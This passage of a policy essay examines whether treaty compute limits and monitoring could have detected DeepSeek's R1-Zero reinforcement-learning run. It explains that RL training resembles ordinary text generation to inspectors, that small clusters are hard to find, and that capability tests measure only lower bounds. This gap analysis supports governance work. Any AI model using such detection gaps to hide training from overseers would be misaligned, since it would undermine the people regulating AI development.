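R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 512 chips for about eight days, while V3's pretraining used 2,048 chips for about 54 days. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At up to 700 watts each, 512 chips draw up to about 0.4 megawatts, while 100,000 draw up to 70 megawatts (own calculation). Neither cluster was conspicuous by these standards, but V3's ran for almost two months, which gave inspectors and informants more time to find it.

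The kind of work in R1-Zero's reinforcement-learning run may do more to conceal it than its size does. During pretraining, all the chips process text and exchange updates almost continuously for weeks. R1-Zero's updates probably needed only 4% to 10% of its GPU-hours. For much of the rest, the chips were generating answers, as they would when serving customers. An inspector checking at random moments would usually have seen a model generating text.

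The amount of text R1-Zero generated during training would not have stood out. Its whole run produced 21 to 53 billion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek's public service generated in three to eight hours in February 2025 (own calculation), though the service used more than three times as many chips.

Reinforcement learning is a problem for any treaty that allows companies to keep running existing models, because it involves both running a model and training it. In the draft, monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. To detect reinforcement learning, inspectors would have to catch the short bursts of training or notice that the model's parameters changed between rounds of answers, as R1-Zero's did 650 times.

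Scher and colleagues therefore rely heavily on a limit on chips, which would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. R1-Zero's cluster was 32 times that size. On 16 chips, the same GPU-hours would have taken almost nine months (own calculation), if a model with 671 billion parameters could be trained on so few. The chip limit would probably have constrained R1 more than the FLOP limits, but it is hard to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes in a later explanation of its thresholds that governments probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably.

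### The case for keeping compute limits

The main argument for limiting compute is that a government can set and enforce a FLOP limit before a model is trained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to limit abilities directly, but a developer learns a model's abilities only after training it, and by then any dangerous model already exists. The European Commission argues more practically that compute, though an "imperfect proxy" for ability, is fairly easy for providers to estimate and combines model size and training data in one number.

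R1 supports this side of the argument more than its small RL budget suggests. It was built on V3-Base, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, enforced before that training, would have prevented R1 too. Developers have also put more compute into reinforcement learning since R1, so total FLOP should now reflect more of what goes into a reasoning model.

Anyone can already download V3-Base, and a limit on new pretraining can't change that. A post-training limit strict enough to stop another R1 would have to be around 10²² FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s can reach that level in about a week, so governments would have to police clusters that are very hard to find.

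Fixed compute limits also become outdated quickly. MIRI estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can match one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP seven to ten months earlier (own calculation). For 2026, MIRI expected a factor of about 20, but its 80% interval ran from 2 to 200, which is too wide for a regulator to adjust a threshold in advance.

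Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on better training methods as well as compute. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would let models keep improving through better algorithms. R1 illustrates their concern, since it combined an existing base model with a method that DeepSeek had published a year earlier.

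### The case for testing abilities instead

Jared Kaplan compared GPT-4o with o3, which scored 22 points higher with almost the same pretraining loss. This is a strong case for measuring ability directly. A test of R1 would have shown the same kind of jump, whatever DeepSeek had declared about its training.

California and New York already require large developers of frontier models to define which abilities would be dangerous, assess their models for them and publish a summary. These rules apply only to models above a compute threshold. That makes sense if the threshold covers the right models, but a model like R1 falls below it, so the rules don't require anyone to assess it.

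Testing every model instead of relying on declared compute would require access and staff. The EU can now demand access, but Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. A rival government is unlikely to grant access to a secret model unless a treaty obliges it to. Without that access, an inspector may have only a declaration and some knowledge of the rival's chips.

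Tests have also become harder to interpret since R1. If a model stops improving at a known answer length, a test that allows that length can measure nearly all its ability. Tillman argues that dangerous-capability tests are much harder for models without such a limit. Tillman thinks the gains may in some cases continue up to 1,000 or even a million times the training level, or have no clear limit. An evaluator with an ordinary budget would then measure only a lower bound on the model's ability.
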